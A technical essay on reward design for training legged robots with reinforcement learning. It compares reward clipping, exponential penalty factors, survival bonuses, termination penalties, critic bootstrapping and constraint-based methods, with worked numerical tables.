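Researchers had seen clipping change an agent's preferences before legged_gym existed. In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play dozens of Atari games with one set of training parameters. Because scores vary enormously between games, the program clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) reports that in *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a pellet and eating a ghost therefore both gave a reward of 1, although a ghost is worth up to 1,600 points. The clipped agent did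 not pursue ghosts any more than pellets. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that if every non-zero reward is larger than one, clipping makes the agent maximise how often it scores rather than its total score.

The clip in legged_gym makes large losses count the same as small ones, as the Atari clip does with gains. DQN's designers clipped rewards for a different reason, to keep the learning updates at a manageable size. When van Hasselt and colleagues removed the Atari clip, typical update sizes across the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could suit them all.

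Pop-Art, which replaced the clip, tracks the mean and spread of the values the network has to predict and trains the network on a rescaled version of them. Whenever the mean or spread changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same in the original scale. The agent then learns from the unclipped rewards, and the typical update sizes span less than two orders of magnitude.

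In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored more than the clipped agent. Across 57 games, it did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32, with a median gain of 0.4 per cent and a mean gain of 34 per cent. The clipped agent did better in the other 25, including *Time Pilot*, where the Pop-Art agent learned to destroy a mothership quickly for a large bonus, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and collected more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which kept both agents from looking more than a dozen or so seconds ahead.

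An agent trained on a changed objective can therefore do well on the original measure. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes the good results to the design of the games, because in many of them collecting lots of rewards of any size is a good strategy. Robot designers have less reason to expect the same, because the size of a torque or an impact often determines whether something breaks.

The benefit of clipping also depended on the learning algorithm. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a standard agent's median score fell from about 60 per cent of human performance to nearly zero without clipping. With Pop-Art, the median fell only from 110 to 101 per cent. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compressing the predicted values later became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, and several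 large-scale agents used it instead of Pop-Art.

However, Pop-Art can't replace the clip when training a walking robot, because it rescales the network's learning targets without changing the objective. A robot whose unclipped total reward is always negative would still get a higher return by falling.

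## Multiplying the task reward by a penalty factor

A reward can stay positive without a cut-off at zero. Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, added up the positive and negative terms separately and combined them in one formula:

total reward = P × exp(−0.2 × C)

The exponential factor is 1 when the penalty total C is zero and shrinks towards zero as C grows, so the robot receives some fraction of the task reward P at every step. Ji and colleagues chose this form to keep the reward positive and discourage early termination. They used it to train Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, to run at up to 3.75 metres per second on flat ground and 3.54 on a slippery plate.

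Their two tracking terms each have a weight of 3, so a robot that tracks perfectly has a task reward of about 6. At that level, the two formulas give:

| Penalty total | Exponential factor | Reward with the factor | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 4.91 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4.02 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.21 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0 |

The clipped and exponential rewards are almost the same for small penalties. For large penalties, the clipped reward is zero, while the exponential reward still differs between penalty totals of 10 and 20.

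The exponential also rewards a robot for staying up when its penalties exceed its task reward on every step, which clipping does not. Suppose the task reward is 0.5 and the penalties total 10 on every step. With clipping, the robot gets zero whether it falls or stays up. With the exponential, it gets 0.068 per step, which at a discount factor of 0.99 adds up to 6.8 if it never falls and 0.07 if it falls after one step. Ji and colleagues also gave a separate reward of −10 when any part of the robot other than its knees and feet touched the ground. This penalty is smaller than the reward for two steps of perfect tracking, so a robot that falls while running well loses far more in future rewards than it does from the penalty.

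The formula works only if P is positive. Ji and colleagues included a foot-timing term in P that can drop to −0.36 when the command is to stand still. This rarely makes P negative, because the tracking rewards would have to be almost zero at the same moment. The air-time term in legged_gym is a bigger problem. In the earlier example of four feet landing together, it is −1.6, which would bring P down to −0.1 even with perfect tracking. A penalty total of 5 would then change the reward from −0.1 to −0.04, so rougher motion would score higher. A designer who borrows the formula should count negative values of such a term towards C.

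### Exchange rates that survive large penalties

If k is the coefficient (0.2 in this case), the reward changes with the penalty C at a rate of −k × P × exp(−k × C), which is never zero as long as P is positive. If C is a weighted sum w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, the rates for c₁ and c₂ are w₁ and w₂ times that expression, so their ratio is w₁/w₂ whatever the robot is doing.

With the A1 weights, a leg contact is always penalized as much as a joint angle 0.1 radians past its limit. Avoiding a contact by using slightly more torque raises the robot's reward even on a very bad step, where the clipped reward would be zero either way.

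The gain may be tiny, though. Each extra unit of penalty removes 18 per cent of the remaining reward. If the task reward is 6, the first unit removes 1.09, the sixth 0.40 and the twenty-first 0.02. Errors in the critic's predictions can easily hide a difference of 0.02.

Penalties also can't remove more than the step's task reward, P, which is the same limit as under the clip. In total they remove P × (1 − exp(−k × C)), which approaches P but never reaches it. The collision penalty of 100 in *Agile But Safe* would still lower the reward of a robot running at top speed by at most 6.9.

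The exchange rate between penalties and tracking does change. One unit of penalty is worth k × P units of task reward, or 1.2 when P is 6 and 0.4 when P is 2. In a plain sum it is always worth 1. This can reverse the ranking of two gaits even when neither has a negative raw sum:

| | Task reward | Penalty total | Raw sum | Reward with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough gait | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.64 |
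| Gentle gait | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.41 |

The clip leaves both raw sums unchanged, so the gentle gait still scores higher, as it does under the plain sum. Under the exponential, the rough gait scores higher. If a policy is best under the clip and its raw sum never drops below zero, it is also best under the plain sum. This isn't guaranteed for the exponential, because it changes the reward on every step that has a penalty.

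Raising the tracking weights makes the penalties matter less with the clip, whereas with the exponential, doubling every term in P only doubles every return, apart from any separate termination penalty. To relax the penalties with the exponential, a designer has to lower the penalty weights or the coefficient.

### Choosing the coefficient

A penalty total of 1/k leaves 37 per cent of the task reward. Ji and colleagues set 1/k to 5, close to the task reward of 6 for perfect tracking. If 1/k equals the task reward P, the multiplied reward starts with the same slope as the plain sum and stays above the clipped reward for every penalty above zero, because exp(−x) is greater than both 1 − x and zero for any positive x. With the A1 weights, perfect tracking gives a task reward of 1.5, and setting 1/k to that value gives k = 2/3.

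The right coefficient also depends on the units of the penalties. Legged_gym multiplies every weight by the 0.02-second time step. This doesn't change which steps the clip sets to zero, but it makes an exponential penalty much weaker. A penalty total of 5 becomes 0.1, so with a coefficient of 0.2 the factor rises from 0.37 to 0.98. Dividing the coefficient by the time step, which makes it 10, restores the original factor.

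A formula published in 2022 seems to contain this kind of error. In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) trained one policy for the four-legged Go1 to trot, pace, bound or pronk (jump with all four feet together) at an operator's request. Because the gait terms added many penalties to the usual ones, they worried that a robot facing too many penalties might abandon its task or end the episode early. They adopted the formula from Ji and colleagues with a coefficient of 0.02.

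The paper's printed weights are small, perhaps because they already include the time step: 0.02 for a leg collision and 0.2 for a joint past its limit. If these weights are multiplied by the coefficient of 0.02, a collision lowers the reward by only 0.04 per cent and a joint-limit violation by 0.4 per cent, so the penalties hardly matter. If they are divided by 0.02, a collision removes 63 per cent of the reward and a joint-limit violation removes almost all of it. Division seems more likely, but anyone reimplementing the reward from the paper should check the code.

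### Effects on learning

The exponential keeps the clip's gradual shift from tracking to smoothness but makes it less abrupt. The next table repeats the earlier comparison of three stages of training, in which the penalty total always drops by 0.2. It uses the A1 coefficient of 2/3:

| Stage | Task reward | Penalty total | Gain with the clip | Gain with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 1.6, then 1.4 | 0 | 0.005 |
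| Middle | 0.8 | 0.9, then 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.063 |
| Late | 1.4 | 0.4, then 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.153 |

With the penalty factor, smoother motion increases the reward slightly from the start of training, and better tracking increases it more. In the early row, raising the task reward from 0.1 to 0.2 while the penalty total stays at 1.6 adds 0.034 to the reward, whereas the clipped reward would still be zero.

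The exponential factor also reduces the effect of exploration noise. In the earlier example with an action-rate weight of 0.1, a robot with perfect tracking received an average reward of 0.06 under the clip, and only 18 per cent of steps had a positive reward. With a coefficient of 2/3, the exponential gives an average of 0.36, and every step has a positive reward. If a designer sets a smoothness weight too high, learning would probably be slow with the exponential, whereas it might stall with the clip.

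### Concentrated violations still score higher

The exponential is a convex function of the penalty total, as the clip is, so it also rewards a robot for packing its violations into a few steps. A steady penalty total of 5 gives a factor of 0.37. Alternating between 0 and 10 gives an average of 0.57. For a task reward of 6:

| Penalties | Average reward with the factor | Average clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
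| 2 on every step | 4.02 | 4 |
| alternating 0 and 4 | 4.35 | 4 |
| 5 on every step | 2.21 | 1 |
| alternating 0 and 10 | 3.41 | 3 |

At high penalties, the exponential favours the uneven gait less strongly than the clip does, with the uneven gait earning about one and a half times as much as the steady one instead of three times as much. At low penalties the exponential is worse, because it still favours the uneven gait. The clip gives both gaits the same reward in the first two rows, since neither gait's total reward ever drops below zero.

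The coefficient determines whether the smooth Policy A or the jerky Policy B from the previous section scores higher. With a coefficient of 2/3, Policy A scores 0.38 and Policy B scores 0.34. Above about 1.47, Policy B scores higher. So a designer who responds to jerky motion by increasing all the penalties can still make the problem worse.

Squared penalties help about equally under both formulas. With the exponential, applying twice the torque on every other step and none in between scores higher than constant torque once the penalty for constant torque cuts the reward below 54 per cent of the task reward. With the clip, the threshold is 50 per cent.

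### Squaring the penalty total

A change to the exponent can remove this preference at low penalties. Atanassov, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping*, trained a Go1 to jump up to 90 centimetres forward using

total reward = P × exp(−C²/σ)

where σ sets how much penalty the robot can incur before the reward drops sharply. With σ = 25, chosen here so that a penalty total of 5 again leaves 37 per cent, the two factors compare as follows:

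| Penalty total | exp(−C/5) | exp(−C²/25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.0000001 |

Small penalties barely reduce the reward. The curve is concave up to a penalty total of about 3.5, so a steady penalty of 2 scores higher than alternating between 0 and 4 (0.85 against 0.76). Above that, the curve is convex and concentrated violations score higher. The drawback is a much flatter tail. At a penalty total of 20, the reward is so close to zero that the learner is no better off than with clipping.

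Atanassov and colleagues were concerned with a jumping robot that learns to stand still, rather than one that falls over. Under a plain sum, standing still can score higher than jumping because it incurs few penalties. Suppose standing gets a task reward of 1 with a penalty total of 0.5, and a decent jump gets 3 with a penalty total of 4. Under the plain sum, standing scores 0.5 and the jump scores −1. Under the formula above, again with σ = 25, standing scores 0.99 and the jump scores 1.58. Because the penalties reduce the task reward by a fraction, a movement with large penalties can still score higher than standing still.

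This works only once the robot can jump well enough to earn the larger task reward. Ablations by Atanassov and colleagues support this. They kept the multiplied reward but retrained the robot without other parts of the method. When no episodes started with the robot already in the air and moving upwards, it never learned to jump in place. When they skipped the vertical jump and trained the long jump directly, the robot soon settled into standing.

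They write that the always-positive reward makes learning more stable, but their ablations vary only the starting states and the order of the tasks, not the reward formula. The baseline in *Walk These Ways* doesn't isolate the formula's effect either, because it used the same formula without the gait penalties. That baseline does show that multiplied penalties can still reduce tracking accuracy. On the flat training ground, it earned 96 per cent of the maximum reward for linear velocity, compared with 88 to 95 per cent for the four gaits, though part of the gap may come from training one network on all four.

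### Rewards built entirely from factors

Some designers don't separate the task reward from the penalties. In *RL + Model-based Control*, Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained four-legged robots to imitate reference motions, using a reward that is the product of seven factors. Four measure how closely the robot matches the reference in height, velocity, turning rate and foot position. The other three measure how little it slips, tilts and changes its commands. Each factor has the form exp(−(error/sensitivity)²).

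A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so the total reward is

exp(−(sum of all the squared, scaled errors))

Multiplying the task reward by a penalty factor fixes the trade-offs between tracking and smoothness, as well as those among the penalties. The sensitivity is 0.05 metres for height and 0.3 metres per second for forward speed, so a height error of 5 centimetres always reduces the reward as much as a speed error of 0.3 metres per second. Either error alone cuts the reward to 37 per cent.

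The weakness of this method is that modest errors compound. If all seven errors are at half their sensitivity, the reward is 17 per cent of the maximum, and at their full sensitivity it is 0.1 per cent. A robot that starts by flailing randomly would get almost no reward to learn from. Kang and colleagues start each episode in a pose taken from a reference motion, which keeps the first errors small.

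*An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* uses linear penalty terms instead of exponential ones. Its energy-saving factor is (1 − power as a share of the maximum) × (1 − torque as a share of the maximum), so a robot using half the maximum power and half the maximum torque keeps a quarter of the reward. A linear term doesn't flatten out as the penalty grows, but it works only for quantities with a known upper limit, and a collision count or a joint acceleration has no obvious maximum.

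Designers also use products for only one part of a reward. In *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026), the velocity reward for a simulated human body is a product of three factors, for forward speed, sideways drift and head rotation, so walking at the right speed can't make up for excessive head rotation. The program adds this product to separately weighted terms for muscle effort, joint range and falls. Effort has a negative weight, so the product alone doesn't keep the total above zero.

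Another option is to turn each penalty into a bonus and add the bonuses up. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) replaces a penalty on power with a reward of exp(−power/μ), where μ is a scaling constant, and does the same for abrupt commands. It does this because it multiplies each step's reward by 1 − δ, where δ is a termination probability tied to constraint violations. If a step has a task reward of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.5, its total is −0.3, and raising δ from 0 to 0.5 improves that to −0.15, so the robot would gain by breaking a safety limit. When every term is positive, a higher δ can only lower the reward.

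When bonuses for low power use and steady commands are added to the task reward, a motionless robot collects nearly all of both, even if it ignores its task. The formula of Ji and colleagues instead multiplies the task reward by a penalty factor, so gentle motion earns little when the task reward is small.

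## Removing the incentive to fall without a floor on the reward

The clip and the exponential factor both keep the reward from going negative by limiting how much penalties can reduce it. A designer can instead keep the plain weighted sum and make falling lose more reward, or take the penalties out of the sum and handle them separately. Rewards in this section are again given before multiplication by the 0.02-second time step, except where the text converts them. The discount factor is 0.99.

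### Survival bonuses

Suppose the survival bonus is b per step and the raw sum is −c on every step. A robot that stays up receives b − c per step, so its return is positive only if b is greater than c. The untrained robot in the nine-term example had a raw sum of −1.557, so it would need a bonus of about 1.56, which is more than the 1.5 it could earn by tracking perfectly.

*HuMBLE* (2026), which uses human motion to train walking policies, includes a constant survival reward at every step, partly to shift the total upwards. No constant can guarantee a positive total, because squared penalties have no upper limit. A moderate bonus can still remove the incentive to fall if the robot thrashes only occasionally, because the return adds up rewards over many steps.

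The bonus doesn't change the relative weights of the terms in the plain sum. A leg contact lowers the reward by the same amount on a bad step as on a good one. Two robots that never fall both gain b/(1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same, and the bonus affects only comparisons that involve a fall.

It is in fact a termination penalty in another form. The survival function in Isaac Lab pays nothing on the step where the robot falls. If the robot survives n steps and falls on the next, its bonuses add up to

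b × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γⁿ × b/(1 − γ)

The discounted sum of a bonus of b per step, paid until the robot falls, equals a constant minus a penalty. The constant is b/(1 − γ) and is the same for every robot. The penalty is also b/(1 − γ), applied at the fall and discounted from that time. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step therefore ranks policies exactly as a termination penalty of 100 does, provided the program bootstraps at time-outs.

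Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MoE-Loco*, used both a survival bonus and a termination penalty when they trained a Go2 to walk on four legs or two. Each has a size of 1, but the bonus is about 100 times as strong a deterrent because a fall incurs the penalty once and forfeits all the bonuses that would have followed. The bonus therefore discourages falling even though its weight is smaller than the tracking weights of 7 and 2.5 for the four-legged gait.

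### Why a large bonus favours standing still

A robot learning to walk passes through many policies that fall, and a large bonus makes those policies look worse than standing. Suppose standing still earns nothing for tracking, walking earns 1 per step, and a beginner walks for n steps before it falls. Standing has a return of b/(1 − γ), and the attempt has a return of (1 + b) × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). The attempt scores higher only if γⁿ is less than 1/(1 + b):

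| Bonus per step | Steps the beginner must stay up | Time at 50 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 s |
| 0.5 | 41 | 0.8 s |
| 1 | 69 | 1.4 s |
| 5 | 179 | 3.6 s |

The simulated Humanoid in OpenAI's Gym, a standard set of test tasks, gets a bonus of 5 for each time step it stays up. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that it can therefore collect almost 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps. The paper's algorithm, which tries random changes to a policy's parameters, found such policies for several of the Gym's walking models. The paper's solution was to subtract the bonus during training. This would be risky for a robot whose penalties outweigh its task reward early in training, because removing the bonus would bring back the incentive to fall.

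If the program also clips the reward, the bonus can be added before or after clipping. *Shape Your Body* has one constant in each place. For a robot with a raw sum of −1.557 on every step, any positive bonus added after clipping is enough to remove the incentive to fall, while a bonus added before clipping has no effect unless it exceeds 1.557.

A large survival bonus added before clipping also makes the clip take effect less often. With a bonus of 2, this robot's total becomes 0.443, which is above zero, so its penalties count in full again. The objective approaches the unclipped sum with a survival bonus, and the robot may learn to stand still to collect the bonus. A large bonus added after clipping carries the same risk, but the clip still limits how much the penalties can lower the reward.

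### How large a termination penalty must be

Suppose a fall costs a termination penalty of K, and the robot loses c per step for as long as it stays up. If it never falls, its return is

−c × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = −c/(1 − γ)

If it ends the episode now, its return is −K. Staying up scores higher only if

K > c/(1 − γ)

For c = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for falling must exceed 50. If the robot also loses c on the step when it falls, the threshold is 49.5.

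A penalty below the threshold doesn't reduce the incentive to fall to some harmless level. With c = 0.5, a robot that loses c for n steps and then pays the penalty has a return of −50 + γⁿ × (50 − K):

| Steps before the fall | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −50 | −100 |
| 50 | −25.8 | −50 | −80.3 |
| 250 | −46.8 | −50 | −54.1 |
| never falls | −50 | −50 | −50 |

With K = 10, each extra step the robot stays up lowers its return, as it does with no penalty, while with K = 100 each extra step raises it.

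The threshold is much higher than the termination weights of −1 to −10 that LeggedGym-Ex's guide suggests. A weight of −10 outweighs a net loss of at most 0.1 per step. The untrained robot in the nine-term example loses 1.557 per step, which would require a penalty of 156. The suggested weights can strengthen the effect of a clip, but a designer who turns the clip off also has to set a larger termination penalty.

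The threshold also depends on the discount factor. At 0.995, a loss of 0.5 per step requires a penalty of 100, and at 0.999 it requires 500. Raising the discount factor can therefore bring back the incentive to fall, even if the reward weights stay the same.

### Isaac Lab's penalty of −200

The termination weight of −200 in the H1 configuration reproduced by Modulabs subtracts only 4 at a fall, because the reward manager multiplies it by the time step, as the documentation page Isaac Lab's *omni.isaac.lab.managers* confirms. The same multiplication applies to the continuing loss, and the time step cancels:

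200 × 0.02 > c × 0.02/(1 − 0.99), which means c < 2

The penalty therefore outweighs any steady loss below 2 per step. For c = 0.5 it passes the test, since the penalty is 200 and the loss adds up to 50. But this holds only if the penalty and the loss are measured at the same stage of the calculation. If a designer reads the loss of 0.5 from the rewards the learner receives, the penalty at that stage is only 4, which is far too small to outweigh a loss of 50.

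A flailing H1 is a more realistic test. Suppose its four hip roll and yaw joints are each 0.3 radians from their default positions, its eight arm joints 0.5 radians and its torso 0.3, while both feet slide along the ground at 1 metre per second. With the configuration's weights, the penalties are 0.24 for the hips, 0.8 for the arms, 0.03 for the torso and 0.5 for the feet, a total of 1.57. If tracking earns nothing, the termination penalty must exceed 157. A weight of −200 is enough, but only if all the other penalties total less than 0.43.

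By the conversion above, a penalty of 200 also equals a survival bonus of 2 per step. The H1 earns the same amount for perfect tracking, since its two tracking terms each have a weight of 1. Early in training, a robot that tracks perfectly until it falls must therefore stay up for 69 steps to score higher than it would by standing still and earning nothing. A penalty weight of −1,000 would raise this to 179 steps.

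Changing the control frequency can alter how the fall penalty compares with the losses from continuing. Multiplying rewards by the time step keeps episode totals independent of the frequency, according to mjlab's documentation page *Rewards*. This works for penalties that accumulate continuously, but a fall is penalized once, so its penalty shrinks with the time step. At 200 steps per second, the penalty of 200 subtracts 1 instead of 4. If the designer also raises the discount factor to 0.9975 to keep the same horizon in seconds, the penalty outweighs a loss of at most 0.5 per step, a quarter of the previous limit.

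### Bootstrapping at a fall

A fixed termination penalty has to outweigh a future that changes as the robot learns. Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, a training system for humanoids built on Isaac Lab, give the general condition. The reward at a fall must be lower than the value of continuing, for every state in which the robot might fall. They replace the fixed comparison with the critic's own prediction:

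reward at a fall = r + γ × V(final state) − σ

Here r is the ordinary reward for that step, V is the critic's prediction of future reward, and σ is a fixed margin, set to 5. An ordinary termination counts future reward as zero, whereas this formula counts it as if the episode had continued and then subtracts σ. For an ending the designer wants, such as reaching a goal, the program adds σ instead. At a time-out, it neither adds nor subtracts σ.

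The next table shows how much a fall changes the outcome compared with continuing, if both lead to a state with the same predicted value:

| Predicted value of continuing | Ordinary termination | With a penalty of 20 | Bootstrapped, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +49.5 | +29.5 | −5 |
| 0 | 0 | −20 | −5 |
| +50 | −49.5 | −69.5 | −5 |

The bootstrapped fall is always worse than continuing, even when the predicted future reward is negative. But a skilled walker immediately loses only 5 by falling, because the formula adds back the predicted future reward that an ordinary termination would have removed.

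The deterrent grows as the critic learns. The critic trains on the same formula, so if it assigns one value V to both the final state and the state just before it, that value must settle where V = r + γV − σ, which gives V = (r − σ)/(1 − γ). This is why Zhao and colleagues describe a margin of 5 as a shift of 500 in value. If the robot was losing c per step, the penalty for falling eventually reaches (c + σ)/(1 − γ), which exceeds the threshold of c/(1 − γ) however large c is.

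The method leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so the penalties keep their relative weights. Before adding the bootstrapped value, the program divides each total reward by a running estimate of its spread, so the same margin can suit tasks with very different reward sizes. At a discount factor of 0.99, a margin of 5 corresponds to about 35 standard deviations of the per-step reward, before a further correction for the size of the returns.

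Zhao and colleagues compared the method with a hand-tuned termination penalty by training a Booster T1 humanoid to stand up from the ground, with five runs for each version. With bootstrapping, more episodes reached their time limit without a failure, and the results varied much less between runs. The team used the same margin for all its tasks, whereas the penalty needed tuning for each.

This is the most direct evidence for any of these alternatives, but it comes from one task and doesn't test a clipped reward. The measure also favors methods that discourage terminations. *DERAIL* warns that an algorithm biased towards long episodes scores well on tasks where the goal is to last longer, even if it has learned nothing else. Posture and joint torques at the end of each episode would show whether the robot also stood up better.

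To reduce the early negative rewards, another of their experiments used simulated forces to hold up a Unitree G1 humanoid at the start of training, like a harness. The forces faded over the first 2,000 updates. Over five runs, the robots with this support left the initial phase of negative rewards sooner and reached a higher final reward. The support keeps the robot from collapsing while it learns, but it doesn't change the objective. If the total reward is still negative once the support is gone, the incentive to fall returns.

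Bootstrapping fails when the critic is wrong, because the critic's prediction becomes part of its own target and an error can feed back into later predictions. Without bootstrapping, a fall ends the episode with no further reward, which gives the critic one certain value to learn from. Zhao and colleagues advise reducing the margin, or fixing the reward first, if the critic's error grows after bootstrapping is switched on. They also suggest treating a mean episode length close to zero as a warning sign of the incentive to fall.

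Bootstrapping is less risky at time-outs than at falls because a robot that runs out of time could have continued, while a robot that falls might not have earned the future reward the critic predicts. Rudin and colleagues found that bootstrapping at time-outs greatly reduced the critic's error, although training could succeed without it. In *Learning to Locomote*, it helped most in tasks whose simulated animals often reached the time limit.

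*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* replaces the zero after a failure with a deliberately low value. Too low a value would make the learner explore too much, so the method adjusts it according to how stationary the situation is when the episode ends. In simulations and on real robots, it reliably learned the best policies across several tasks and reward designs. With either this method or AGILE, the designer doesn't have to make every reward positive. AGILE applies a fixed margin to the critic's prediction, while this method adjusts how far it underestimates.

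### Turning violations into lost future reward

The remaining methods take penalties out of the weighted sum. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, introduced Constraints as Terminations, which gives each quantity a physical limit and makes a violation cost the robot part of its future. For each constraint i, the program measures the excess eᵢ, such as the torque above 3 newton-metres, and computes

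δ = the largest value of pᵢ × min(eᵢ/mᵢ, 1) over all constraints

Here mᵢ is a moving average of the largest recent excess, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability the designer allows for constraint i. The program multiplies the step's reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The simulated robot keeps moving, so it can still learn to recover.

Suppose a joint applies 4 newton-metres, which is 1 over its limit, the largest recent excess is 2, and pᵢ is 0.25. Then δ = 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125, and the violation multiplies the return by 1 − δ = 0.875. This lowers the return from 100 to 87.5 for a robot that earns 1 per step, but raises it from −100 to −87.5 for a robot that loses 1 per step. The method therefore deters violations only if the return is positive. Keeping the reward at or above zero ensures that the return is never negative.

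Chane-Sane and colleagues assume nonnegative rewards and note that any reward with a lower bound would work, since a designer can add a constant to it. That constant works like a survival bonus, and adding 1 to every reward increases the return lost to the violation above by 12.5.

The method can punish a violation much more heavily than the clip. With the A1 weights and the clip, a robot that is tracking perfectly loses at most 1.5 for a collision. If the designer sets pᵢ to 1 for collisions, the worst collisions take away that robot's whole return of 150. As with the clip, a robot with a low expected return has less to lose.

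Constraints trade off differently from terms in a sum, because only the constraint with the largest termination probability δ counts on a given step. Other violations on that step add no penalty. Two violations with δ = 0.25 leave 75 per cent of the future reward if they coincide and 56 per cent if they happen one after the other. The trade-offs also shift during training. As the largest recent excess shrinks from 2 newton-metres to 0.5, δ for an excess of 0.5 rises from 0.0625 to 0.25.

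Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms. Collisions and hard footfalls had a maximum probability of 1. For most of the others, including torque, the maximum rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. They compared the method on flat simulated ground with three alternatives, training each four times:

| Method | Total tracking reward | Time over the torque limit |
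|---|---|---|
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, which adds constraint penalties to the training loss | 593.2 | 8% |
| Every maximum probability set to 1 | 0 | – |
| Termination at any violation | 0 | – |

The last two failed completely because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so strict termination left it with no reward to learn from. A policy trained with a clipped reward can stall for a similar reason when the raw sum of its reward terms is negative on nearly every step.

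Tests on the real robot covered stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body, with 40 attempts per obstacle. The policy succeeded in 79.4 per cent of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A version that also treated velocity tracking as a constraint succeeded in 90.6 per cent of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.7 per cent of the time. Most of the difference in success rate came from walking up stairs sideways, which the first policy often did not attempt.

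When the style constraints, such as keeping the body level, applied on rough ground as well as flat, success dropped to 34.4 per cent. Climbing requires the robot to tilt, so a limit that suits flat ground can make an obstacle impassable. These experiments show that the method can enforce torque limits on hardware, but none of them included a plain or clipped weighted sum, so they don't measure how much the method improves on a well-tuned reward.

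### The humanoid follow-up

Leziart, Morisawa and Kanehiro applied the method to a simulated H1 in *Learning Humanoid Loco-manipulation with Constraints as Terminations*. They kept most of the earlier settings, cut the walking reward to velocity tracking and one torque penalty, and turned joint limits, foot clearance, gait timing and other requirements into constraints. The robot learned to cross rough ground without sensing it. A second policy learned to carry a box from one pillar to another, although that task needed many more reward terms.

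The torque penalty may make the total reward negative again. Leziart and colleagues chose its weight to make it about a tenth of the tracking reward. If perfect tracking earns 1.5, that suggests a penalty of roughly 0.15. A robot that tracks badly might earn only 0.027, for a total of −0.123, and a termination probability of 0.25 would raise that to −0.092. All their walking policies learned to balance and move, so any incentive to fall evidently didn't prevent learning.

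The constraints on foot clearance and foot tilt took effect after 20 per cent of training. The tracking reward then fell in most runs, because the robot suddenly violated limits it had never had to meet. It fell most in runs whose learning rate decreased during training, probably because those policies could no longer adapt quickly. Giving the critic extra information from the simulator, such as contact forces and foot heights, produced the best results over five runs. Every experiment used Constraints as Terminations, so these comparisons of training setups don't measure the benefit of the method itself.

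### A separate limit for each penalty

Constrained optimisation lets a designer set a budget for each penalty and maximise the task reward within those budgets:

maximise the expected return, subject to Jᵢ ≤ εᵢ for every penalty i

Jᵢ is the expected amount of penalty i, and εᵢ is its limit. Kim, Oh and colleagues used this approach for legged robots in *Not Only Rewards but Also Constraints* (2023). According to Chane-Sane and colleagues, Kim's team modified the interior-point policy optimisation algorithm and trained four-legged robots to walk on rough terrain.

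An interior-point method adds a term for each constraint that drops steeply near the limit:

expected return + (1/t) × [log(ε₁ − J₁) + log(ε₂ − J₂) + …]

The number t controls how sharply the terms drop. The effective weight on penalty i is 1/(t × (εᵢ − Jᵢ)), so it depends on how much of the budget remains. For a limit of collisions on 5 per cent of steps, with t = 100:

| Steps with a collision | Remaining budget | Effective weight |
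|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.25 |
| 4% | 1% | 1 |
| 4.9% | 0.1% | 10 |

A plain sum would keep the same weight in every row. Here the robot can use torque freely while it is well within its torque budget, but using less torque never allows it to exceed its collision budget. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward generally can't express this kind of preference.

The method is more complicated to implement because, as Chane-Sane and colleagues point out, it needs extra critics to predict the constrained quantities and extra terms in the training loss. The logarithm is also undefined once a policy exceeds its budget, as an untrained policy usually does, so the limits have to start loose or the algorithm has to adjust them. N-P3O, the weaker method in the Solo-12 comparison, uses some techniques from Kim and colleagues but a different underlying algorithm, so its result isn't a test of their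 method.

Taking the penalties out of the reward leaves mainly tracking terms, which are never negative, so falling no longer raises the return. The incentive to fall can return, however, if the designer sets the penalty budgets as limits on discounted totals. A robot that collides on 10 per cent of its steps accumulates a discounted total of 10 if it never falls, but only 3.95 if it falls after 50 steps. With a limit of 5, only the robot that falls stays within its budget. A limit on the share of steps with a collision avoids this, because that share is 10 per cent for both robots.
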